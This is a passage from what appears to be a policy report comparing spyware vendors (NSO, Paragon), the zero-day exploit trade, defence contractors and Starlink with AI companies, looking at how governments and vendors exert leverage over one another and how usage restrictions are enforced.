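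WhatsApp sued NSO in California in 2019 after finding that NSO had used its service to target about 1,400 people. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that Hamilton thought the award was excessive and cut it to about $4 million that October, but also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. The injunction was probably the more serious loss for NSO, because it barred the company from using one of the main ways into a phone.

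Enforcing it has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, said it had disrupted new NSO attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links, and asked Hamilton to hold the company in contempt. *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (The Straits Times, 2026) still described NSO as blacklisted. Hamilton refused Meta's request in October. A Meta investigator had found 23 accounts that he linked to NSO, but Meta would not reveal exactly how, for fear of teaching spyware makers to avoid detection. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Hamilton's view that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by giving so little detail. Apple dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 because of a similar worry.

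Individual victims have had less success in court than WhatsApp. On 30 September 2026 the same federal court dismissed a lawsuit against NSO by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute, which represents the journalists, plans to appeal.

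NSO survived all this, but in October 2025 it confirmed that an American investment group had bought control of it. The Israeli press reported that the film producer Robert Simonds led the group. NSO said it would stay in Israel and under the defence ministry's supervision.

### Paragon's break with Italy

Paragon presented itself as the responsible alternative to NSO. It told COPASIR that it sold only to public bodies in states that could guarantee human rights and civil liberties. Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence services both bought its spyware, Graphite, in 2023. Their contracts forbade them to use it on journalists or human rights activists, and their licence reportedly did not include access to a phone's microphone or camera.

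On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. Seven of the targeted phone numbers were Italian. Those who came forward included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who work for a charity that rescues migrants at sea. Fanpage had exposed links between the Italian prime minister's party and young fascists.

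Within a week, The Guardian and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Paragon had ended its contracts with Italy. The Italian government told parliament on 12 February that nobody had cancelled anything. According to COPASIR, Paragon and the two services agreed on 14 February to stop using Graphite on new targets, and later decided to end the contracts.

Paragon said in June that it had cut ties with Italy because the government refused its help in finding out whether anyone had used the system against Cancellato. According to The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit*, no spyware maker had previously acknowledged in public that it ended a government's contract over abuse. Italy replied that checking the logs would have been invasive and impossible to verify, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. Both sides agree that Italy turned down Paragon's offer, but they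 disagree about who ended the relationship and when. The break is therefore weaker evidence that Paragon withdrew on principle than its statement implies.

Paragon also had a commercial motive to leave Italy. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had signed a $2 million contract for Graphite in September 2024. Within weeks the Biden administration froze the contract to check whether it complied with the executive order, and the freeze was still in place when the Italian scandal broke. Keeping an abusive customer could have counted against Paragon in that review. Nobody has shown that this was why it left, but the two Italian agencies were probably worth much less to Paragon than access to the American market.

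ICE lifted the freeze in August 2025. In July 2026, nearly two years after the contract was signed, Senator Gary Peters demanded to know why the agency had bought the spyware (CBS News, *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*). Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, which oversees ICE, also asked whether the agency had used it inside the United States (Shaw 2026, *Sen Peters Demands Answers on ICE's $2 Million Graphite Purchase*).

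### What Paragon could see

Paragon told COPASIR that it did not know whom its customers targeted or what they collected. Graphite keeps a database of the material taken from phones and an audit register, both on the customer's premises. The register logs every operation and login, including Paragon's maintenance visits. COPASIR reports that the customer can delete material from the database but not entries from the register.

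This explains how Paragon could claim not to know its customers' targets and still offer to check whether Cancellato was one of them. The logs held the evidence, but Paragon needed permission from Italy, the customer under suspicion, to read them. When Italy refused, the only penalty Paragon had left was to stop serving it, which gave the company no better access to the logs.

COPASIR members visited both services, searched the database and the register for Cancellato's number, and found neither the number nor any request for permission to monitor him. This is real oversight, more than most spyware victims get, and the committee includes members of both government and opposition parties. But the digital-rights group Osservatorio Nessuno (2025) asks whether the members simply trusted what the system's own screens displayed. The committee also contradicts itself about deletion, writing in one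 place that customers can erase collected data themselves and in another that they need the supplier's help.

A foreign agency might have hacked Cancellato's phone, in which case both COPASIR's finding and WhatsApp's warning could be correct. Paragon bars its customers from targeting phone numbers from certain countries, but Italy isn't one of them.

A week after COPASIR approved its report, *Graphite Caught* (Marczak and Scott-Railton, 2025), published by Citizen Lab, presented forensic evidence that someone had used Graphite on journalists' iPhones. One of the journalists worked with Cancellato at Fanpage. Giovanni Donzelli, COPASIR's vice president and a member of the prime minister's party, called the committee's report "more relevant" than the work of a "privately funded Canadian laboratory" (Value the Markets, *US-backed Israeli company's spyware used to target European journalists,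 Citizen Lab finds*).

Casarini and Caccia's case is clearer, and it matters more for usage restrictions. COPASIR confirmed that the services had monitored both men, and it found the monitoring lawful. It also reported that the services had kept to Paragon's contract, which banned targeting human rights activists, because they had monitored the men on suspicion of aiding irregular immigration and not "as" activists. On that reading, the clause protects almost nobody, because an agency can nearly always name some activity other than activism as its reason for spying on an activist.

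### Whether anyone answered for it

Paragon's withdrawal left two intelligence services without a tool and drew attention to the case, but it did not establish who had spied on the journalists. In a June 2025 statement published by LaPresse (2025), the company referred questions about the journalists to the Italian government and said it was willing to cooperate with investigations if Italy wished. A year later, Italian prosecutors were still waiting for answers to requests they had sent to Israel, according to *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026).

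COPASIR recommended one useful reform, which was to require a prosecutor's approval before Italian agencies copy stored messages. They already need that approval to intercept live conversations, but they can copy stored messages with only the government's permission. The committee also recommended new rules to stop messaging companies from exposing lawful operations when they warn users about spyware. One option was for an official body to check before any warning goes out. This would protect legitimate investigations, but a dishonest government could also have used it to keep the Italian scandal secret.

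The record elsewhere in Europe is little better. In February 2026, a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, which sold the Predator spyware. Rijtano calls it the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The sentences are suspended pending appeal, and nobody has identified the officials who ordered the surveillance. Victims in Spain and Hungary can't get even basic information because the authorities cite national security. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed notifying victims and paying their legal costs, but neither the European Commission nor the member states have followed up.

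Paragon has prospered since leaving Italy. The American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought it in 2024 and merged it with REDLattice, a US cyber security contractor whose parent company's directors include a former CIA executive and a former Army chief of staff, according to Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). The combined business earned $267 million in the year to June 2026, 29% more than the year before. It plans to list on the Nasdaq around the end of 2026, according to *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026).

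The listing will force the company to publish more about its business and give shareholders some influence. The campaign group Access Now is already trying to use investors this way. *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026) describes the group's letters to four pension funds that had invested in AE Industrial. But shareholders can also push a company to sell more.

### Which lessons apply to AI companies

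Some of these lessons are hard to apply to AI companies because their businesses differ from those of spyware vendors. A spyware vendor has one product, made for breaking into phones, and a few dozen possible customers. It can't export without its home state's permission. A company like Anthropic sells a general-purpose product to millions of civilian users, so it can refuse a defence ministry and still have a business. Blacklisting it also harms far more third parties than blacklisting a spyware vendor, because hospitals and software firms use Claude.

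AI companies and spyware vendors became more alike in their dependence on their home states during 2026. The June export order gave Washington much the same control over Mythos 5 as Israel has over Pegasus, including a say in who the customers are. If the US government regularly uses this kind of control, Israel's record suggests that it will eventually grant access to the best models as a diplomatic favour. That may serve American interests, but it would do little to protect the people a favoured government uses the models against.

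The American measures against NSO also show that a government can use its power over vendors for opposite purposes. The Commerce Department blacklisted NSO for letting its customers do too much, whereas the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it considered the company's limits on military use too strict. People who want governments to be able to discipline reckless AI companies have to accept that a similar power can be used against cautious ones, unless the law defines the misconduct narrowly.

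Paragon's experience with its Italian contract is the most relevant to AI companies. Italy's intelligence services decided who counted as an activist, much as OpenAI's agreement reportedly lets the Pentagon define "mass surveillance". A restriction on surveillance would be stronger if it banned specific acts, such as analysing bulk location records of Americans, regardless of how the customer classifies the people in them. Paragon also needed its customer's cooperation to check for abuse. Anthropic would need similar cooperation because it can't see how the Pentagon uses an installed model.

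The methods outsiders used to discover spyware abuses may not work at all for abuses of AI. Citizen Lab found traces of spyware on victims' phones, and WhatsApp noticed attacks passing through its service. An agency that uses a language model to profile someone from purchased records never touches that person's phone, so a laboratory would have nothing to examine and a messaging company would have no attack to warn about. The evidence would probably have to come from the agency's logs or from someone who works there.

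## What the trade in software flaws shows

Spyware vendors, intelligence agencies and their contractors buy many of the software flaws they exploit. A zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, is unusual to sell because it is only information. The seller can't take it back, and it loses most of its value once the maker learns of it and users install the patch.

### How governments buy flaws

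Researchers find flaws by reading code or by feeding a program malformed input until it crashes. They can report a flaw to the software's maker, which may pay a reward called a bug bounty, but governments often pay much more. Brokers buy flaws from independent researchers and resell them to agencies. Contractors employ their own researchers and deliver finished exploits.

The price of an exploit depends little on the labour of writing it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, reports that the median exploit took 22 days to write and that the buyer often sets the price, however long the work took. In 2016 Zerodium, a broker that published its prices, offered up to $1.5 million for a way into an iPhone. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that its own prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised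 up to $20 million for tools to break into phones.

Sellers are in a weaker position than these prices suggest. A buyer wants proof that the flaw exists, but a detailed proof can reveal the secret. Delay is also risky because the software's maker may fix the flaw first. Charlie Miller, a former NSA employee, said in 2007 that he had sold a Linux flaw to a US government buyer for $50,000, but that Microsoft had fixed a PowerPoint flaw he found before he could sell it. Buyers often pay in instalments that stop if somebody fixes the flaw. A seller can offer the same flaw to several agencies, but one customer's careless attack may expose it for all of them, so exclusive access costs more.

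In principle, a seller could punish a customer for misusing an exploit by reporting the flaw to the software's maker. But the report would also ruin the exploit for the seller's other customers, and few agencies would buy from that seller again. An AI company has no comparable power over a model installed on the Pentagon's systems.

### How long a flaw stays secret

Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-days and their exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016. They got the data from a group of exploit developers whose name they withheld. They checked whether anyone had since made each flaw public, and estimated that such flaws last an average of 6.9 years after discovery. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reports that a quarter did not last 18 months and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The study found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted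 how long it would last.

They also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days within a year. An agency that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it, but that risk is small if hardly anyone does.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap. Different people reported the same flaw in widely used software 12.7% of the time overall, with rates of 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones. In an earlier version, they suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That figure is shaky because it depends on an estimate of how many flaws the NSA uses.

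The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed one by a Chinese agency that kept quiet about it, and their figure is probably too low. Herr and colleagues looked at popular products that many people search with similar tools, so their figure may be too high for obscure software. Both estimates predate AI models that can search the same code thousands of times, and rediscovery has probably become more common since.

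### Who decides whether to keep a flaw

The US government has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, it works roughly as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA.
2. Other agencies, including the Treasury and the Commerce Department, say whether they have an interest in it and whether they would keep or disclose it.
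3. They consider how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it could yield.
4. A review board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. If it chooses disclosure, an agency tells the software's maker, preferably within seven working days. The board reconsiders flaws it has kept every year.

This policy is set by the executive branch, so a president can change it without Congress. It also has a large gap, because an agency's agreement with a seller can restrict what the government discloses. Dark Reading's *White House releases new charter for using, disclosing security vulnerabilities* quotes Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objecting that such non-disclosure agreements are "reportedly very common in this area".

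After two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI wanted to read a locked iPhone that one of them had used. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of the phone's protections, and Apple refused. The FBI dropped the case in March 2016 because an outside firm had opened the phone. Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000, and in 2021 the Washington Post identified the firm as Azimuth Security.

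The FBI had bought the use of a method for opening phones without the rights to its technical details, and said it therefore knew too little about the flaw to submit it for review. Nobody in government could weigh the benefit of opening more phones against the risk to everyone else who owned one. Mozilla, which had written the faulty code, soon found and fixed the flaw, making the method useless.

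Apple's refusal delayed the FBI by only a few weeks, because the bureau could buy a way into the phone from someone else. The seller's contract, which hardly anyone knew about, restricted the government more than Apple's public refusal did.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that sell network products there to report any flaw in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. The rule also restricts publishing flaws before a fix is ready and forbids sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. Later that year, Alibaba's cloud business found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and told the software's American maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for not promptly reporting the flaw to the government too.

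The Chinese rule can speed up repairs, but it also gives the state newly found flaws that it could exploit before anyone fixes them. A Chinese company that finds a flaw in its own product has almost no leverage over its government, because it has to report the flaw and has nothing else to bargain with.

### The theft at Trenchant

Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its closest intelligence allies. Trenchant controlled misuse mainly by choosing its customers carefully. Its general manager, Peter Williams, had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

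Williams stole at least eight exploits or parts of exploits, which CyberScoop reports were meant only for the US government and its allies. He sold them to Operation Zero, a broker that says it resells to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. In February 2026 a US court sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison. The US Treasury announced sanctions against Operation Zero the same day.

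He had sold the tools for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. At about $500,000 each, they sold for a small fraction of the top price that Operation Zero advertised. Some were only components, and because the tools were stolen, he couldn't openly seek other offers to bargain for a higher price.

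Trenchant's choice of customers did not protect it from theft by its own general manager. An exploit is a small file, and the owner still has the original after a thief copies it, so the owner may not notice for years that a rival has it too. AI companies face the same danger with the flaws their models find. Theft of a model would be worse, because the thief could use it to find new flaws after the old ones had been fixed.

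### What AI does to the supply

Researchers recorded more than 100,000 software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws, and which kinds they discover.

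The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the number of flaws has doubled, so attackers are exploiting about twice as many as before.

People repair flaws much more slowly than models find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its models have found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were fixed, though the ledger may lag behind the actual repairs.

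Until maintainers repair those flaws, the details amount to a stockpile, even though Anthropic collected them for defence. Williams went to prison for selling eight exploits. A thief would have thousands of flaws to choose from, though most of those in the ledger are probably much less useful to a spy than anything Trenchant made.

AI is also finding far more flaws than the equities process has had to handle. In the first public count, the US government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. A board of officials can debate a few dozen flaws one at a time, but not thousands. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process must change because AI is discovering so many flaws. Daniel helped run the process as President Obama's cyber security coordinator.

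### What AI companies choose to disclose

American law generally doesn't require a company that finds a flaw in someone else's software to tell anybody. The equities process applies to agencies, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws only in their own products. AI companies mostly follow the customs of security researchers, who tell the maintainer privately and often allow about 90 days for a fix before publishing.

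These customs leave a lot of room for choice. OpenAI adopted a five-stage plan in October under which maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). Anthropic gave the organisations it chose as Glasswing partners months of extra time to find and repair their own flaws. A company that controls both the model and the list of early users has more influence over who is safe than any broker has had.

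In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

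Officials may have asked for more than consultation. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

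The NSA both protects American secrets and breaks other countries' codes, so it could want a delay to give defenders time, to keep a weakness for itself, or both. Public evidence favours the defensive explanation, since on 2 December the agency urged everyone to move to the newer standards. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues against a pause because adversaries can make the same discoveries anyway.

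Such requests have a precedent. In 1981 a committee of American academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. A cryptographer who ignored the NSA risked little. But the government had already made Anthropic take two models offline in June, so an AI company may treat a request as an order.

### Early notice to the government

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary system for early notice. Developers can give the government access to a model with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

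An agency could gain more from thirty days with such a model than from early notice of any particular flaw, because it could use the model to search for flaws before most defenders had access. The order calls for rules on how the government uses a model during that time but leaves officials and developers to write them.

The White House set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. Companies can submit flaws that their models have found, and Gold Eagle checks them, removes duplicates and sends the most urgent to those who can repair them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* reports that it coordinates repairs but does not order them. Participation is voluntary, and existing channels for reporting flaws remain open, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

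The Pentagon helps manage Gold Eagle. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon and breaks into foreign computers, may therefore learn about flaws before anyone repairs them, as the Chinese state does. American companies can decline to take part, and the clearinghouse exists to get flaws fixed, but the order does not specify whether an agency may exploit a reported flaw before it is repaired. A clear ban on such use would give companies a better reason to report flaws.

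### Who gains from abundance

An exploit that is worth $200,000 a year to an agency while it works would be worth about $1.4 million if it lasted 6.9 years, the average in Ablon and Bogart's study. If AI helped others find and fix the flaw within a year, the exploit would be worth at most $200,000, and someone with only that flaw to sell would lose most of their bargaining power.

But the agency now needs a new exploit every year, so it will value a supplier that can keep producing them. This favours the owner of the best model, but that owner can also refuse to let the agency use the model for attacks. Searches with Mythos Preview were cheap enough for an agency with access to run constantly.

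The shift won't be complete. Flaws in well-defended products such as iPhones may become scarcer as AI helps manufacturers find and fix them, and people who can still break in could charge more than ever. Rival models, including open-weight ones such as Kimi K3, also limit what any one AI company can demand.

An AI company can also weaken an intelligence agency without refusing it anything. If the company finds a flaw that the NSA has been using for years and reports it to the maintainer, the NSA loses its access, and the company may never know. Agencies that depend on old flaws therefore have a reason to ask the company to delay its reports, but they can't explain that reason without revealing that they use the flaws.

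An abundance of known flaws could improve oversight in one respect. An agency that uses a model to find a flaw, instead of buying a finished exploit, knows how the flaw works and has no outside seller whose contract forbids disclosure, so it could not give the FBI's reason for keeping a flaw out of the equities process.

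## What defence contractors and satellite operators show

Defence contractors have had leverage over the Pentagon for much longer than AI companies have. Their critics accuse them of overcharging for weapons, but seldom of restricting how the armed forces use them.

### One buyer and few sellers

In the 1990s the number of large American aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). By 2020 three suppliers made 90% of the Pentagon's missiles, and only General Dynamics made tracked combat vehicles. Companies merged as military budgets shrank. A firm that lost a bid for a big contract might also wait years for the next one, and some firms could not afford to keep their engineers until then.

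Contractors also depend on the Pentagon, which is often the only customer for their products. The Pentagon has a lot of power while several companies are competing for a contract, but once it signs, the winner has more. An air force that owns hundreds of fighters won't scrap them just because one part has become expensive, and it may not have the right to let another company make that part.

Under American procurement rules, rights to technical data mostly depend on who paid for the development. The government can usually show the drawings to rival manufacturers if it paid, but usually not if the company did. Many weapons contain both government-funded and privately funded parts. The government may have the data for most of an aircraft but not for a few privately developed components, and without that missing data it can't hold a competition to maintain or upgrade the whole aircraft. Procurement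 specialists call this "Swiss cheese" data rights.

The Department of Defense concedes that studies have found no strong correlation between mergers and the prices of its weapons programmes. Hold-up is easier to show for individual parts.

### TransDigm's spare parts

TransDigm, a company based in Cleveland, buys firms that make specialised aircraft parts and have no direct competitor. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021) explains how such firms come about. While a manufacturer is designing an aircraft, several companies compete to supply, say, a latch, which keeps the price down. The winner is often the only company that makes the latch from then on, and airlines and air forces may need replacements for another 25 to 30 years. TransDigm charges what customers are willing to pay, and customers who need a part with one supplier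 have to pay that price because they can't buy it elsewhere.

The Pentagon's inspector general examined 153 TransDigm contracts from January 2017 to June 2019 and treated any profit above 15% as excessive. By that standard, TransDigm earned at least $20.8 million too much. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Seeks Refunds as Pressure Piles on Spare Parts Maker TransDigm* puts the total price of the contracts at $38.3 million, so the Pentagon paid a little over twice what the auditors considered reasonable. The excess on individual parts ranged from 2.8% to 3,850.6%, according to Bloomberg Law's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits* (2021).

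TransDigm (2021) replied that the auditors had found no wrongdoing and had used arbitrary standards. The 15% limit is a matter of judgement, and a firm that keeps an old production line open for small orders could reasonably ask for more, but that would hardly explain the highest figures.

Congress's main protection against such prices is the Truth in Negotiations Act. When a contract is above a set value and there is no competition, the company must disclose its costs and certify that the figures are accurate, complete and current. The threshold was $2 million at the time of the audit, and $750,000 before July 2018. The audited contracts averaged about $250,000. On contracts that small, Pentagon buyers could ask for cost figures but not require them. They asked about 26 parts, and TransDigm gave them figures for two. The buyers mostly had to compare the price with earlier prices, which doesn't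 help if the earlier prices were also too high.

The inspector general later obtained the figures for all but one of the contracts. But by then the Pentagon had agreed the prices, and the auditors could only recommend that it ask for a voluntary refund.

TransDigm had already refunded about $16 million in 2019, after a previous audit and a hostile congressional hearing. Defense News (2021) reports that an executive called the refund "in the best interest of the company" and not an admission of wrongdoing. At a U.S. House hearing in 2022, the committee's chair said that TransDigm "did not change its behavior". The new audit doesn't show that, because it covered contracts only up to June 2019, and most of them must predate the refund. It is better evidence that the law had not changed. Auditors had been reporting the same problem for 23 years. Congress adopted neither of the two amendments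 that Pentagon officials had proposed for the 2021 defence bill, one of which would have made companies hand over cost figures when prices alone were not enough.

### Which remedies would work for AI

Most of these remedies would do little when the government is buying an AI model. In the 1990s Congress exempted commercial products from certified cost disclosure, mainly to make buying them faster and cheaper. The Department of Defense says commercial items have made up more than 88% of its new awards since 2011. A model that thousands of businesses already use fits this category easily. Competition between suppliers also removes the duty to disclose costs, and the Pentagon had four AI suppliers from July 2025.

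Many AI deals are probably "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules. Bowne recommends that Congress let the Pentagon use them more widely, because AI firms prefer contracts they can negotiate quickly and change as the work develops. This would probably attract more suppliers, but would leave officials with fewer rights to see suppliers' costs.

Cost figures would be less useful for AI in any case. An auditor can work out what a latch costs to make, but much of a model's cost comes from training, which the company spreads across all its customers, with no obvious way to calculate the Pentagon's share. The price that businesses pay is a better check, at least when the Pentagon buys the same product, but Claude Gov has no civilian price to compare.

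When a company has paid for development itself, as AI companies mostly have, the standard rules on data rights give the government the fewest rights. The Department of Defense therefore recommends negotiating early, while several companies are still competing, for the rights it will need. The same advice applies to usage restrictions. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for new terms only after it had come to depend on Claude.

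An inspector general can also investigate the Pentagon's own conduct, whatever kind of contract it has signed. For AI, this may matter more than auditing prices, because an inspector could read agency records that the supplier never sees.

Like AI companies, and unlike most big weapons makers, many TransDigm businesses sell little directly to the Pentagon. Of the 19 in the audit, 13 made about a tenth or less of their sales that way. A Pentagon threat to stop buying means much less to such a company than to one that builds only warships.

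### Starlink in 2022

SpaceX's Starlink, a satellite internet service, also has a large civilian market. Ukraine's army came to depend on it soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. People often confuse two incidents from that September.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, turned down a Ukrainian request to provide coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered existing coverage switched off, but later conceded that this account was flawed. Musk says there had never been any coverage there.

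The US government could do little about the refusal. SpaceX was receiving no American money for Starlink in Ukraine at the time of the request, so Washington had no contract for the service to enforce. A congressional aide said that the Senate Armed Services Committee was gathering information but had not opened a formal investigation (Dennis and Tiron, *Elon Musk’s Starlink service denial in Ukraine war operation prompts Senate scrutiny*, 2023). Three senators asked the Pentagon whether other contractors could cut off a service on their own, which they thought would pose "grave national security risks" (Axios, *Senators call for answers from DOD on Musk's use of Starlink*, 2023).

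The other incident took place around Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to recapture. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, cites three people who said Musk ordered an engineer to cut coverage there. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian official blamed the outage for the failure to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, a town Ukraine later took.

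The evidence for the Kherson order is weaker than the evidence for the Crimea refusal, which Musk confirmed himself. The Ukrainian accounts support the claim of an outage, but only the three unnamed people link it to Musk. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying an error. Musk had written in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing."

If the report is right, Musk did at Kherson what the Pentagon later feared Anthropic might do. SpaceX had the technical means because it runs its own satellites, whereas Anthropic did not. Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon in a panic and were told little. The alleged order did not become public for almost three years, so legislators could not have investigated it when it mattered most.

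SpaceX has also used its technical control of Starlink to enforce limits on its use in weapons. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent some uses, including drone attacks.

### Starshield in 2026

One answer to the senators' worry was for the US government to buy the service itself. Ukraine now also uses Starshield, a military service that the US government buys from SpaceX and that runs on the commercial Starlink satellites. In October 2026 Starshield began cutting the connection to any equipment moving faster than 100 miles an hour, which hampered the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian ones.

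Two months later it was still unclear who had decided this:

- The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the limit, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Ordered Starlink Movement Limit Affecting Ukraine Drones, WSJ Reports* (2026). Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no directive to restrict the service.
- Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, cite sources who traced the order to the White House. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that anyone there had given it.
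- Musk said that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on Starshield. President Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon."

The two news reports could both be right if somebody in the White House asked for the limit and Musk passed the order on. *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) cites a CNN report that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told some lawmakers that the original decision came from the White House. SpaceX lifted the October restrictions late that month, but in November President Zelensky complained of new ones, which the company denied.

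This time legislators responded within weeks. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Musk that SpaceX had given no substantive response to repeated requests for a briefing. Himes (2026) asked whether the company was making "life-or-death decisions on its own initiative" and said its conduct called all its federal contracts into question.

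Himes was due to become the committee's chairman in January 2027, and could then try to block money for SpaceX's government systems until he got answers. But the American military relies on those systems too, so Congress would be threatening to harm its own forces. Mollman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* that in early December one Republican wanted to question Musk and Hegseth together, and another suggested that the Pentagon might build its own satellite network. Ukraine was already finding workarounds for Starlink and its NATO allies wanted alternatives, according to Tucker and Lawrence (2026) in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*.

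A government contract gave Congress more to investigate than it had in 2022, but the contract did not make clear who was in control. Officials and the company could each say the other had decided. An agency that uses an AI model through a supplier's cloud could face the same problem if someone changes the model's behaviour. The agency's contract could prevent this by requiring a record of every change and who ordered it, and giving inspectors access to that record.

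### The threat to withdraw Dragon

In June 2025 Musk and President Trump fell out over a spending bill. Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would decommission Dragon, the spacecraft NASA relies on to carry astronauts and cargo. Musk withdrew his threat within hours.

Musk made this decision alone and in public. Reuters reported that NASA's lawyers felt they had to explore whether his post counted as notice that SpaceX was terminating its contract. The government could have sued for breach of contract or tried to use the Defense Production Act, but neither would have produced another spacecraft quickly. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of NASA, said the government needed "contractual assurances" that Musk would not cut off services. Musk retracted the threat before Congress or a court needed to act.

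Anthropic refused two uses of its product and offered to keep supplying it for the rest. Musk threatened to withdraw a product entirely, for a reason unrelated to how NASA used it. His threat is much closer to a company using its position to influence a government, which Palmer Luckey and others fear from AI companies. But it changed nothing, perhaps because SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts and would have suffered badly too.

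### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli news organisations reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Employees had been protesting for months against the company's work for Israel.

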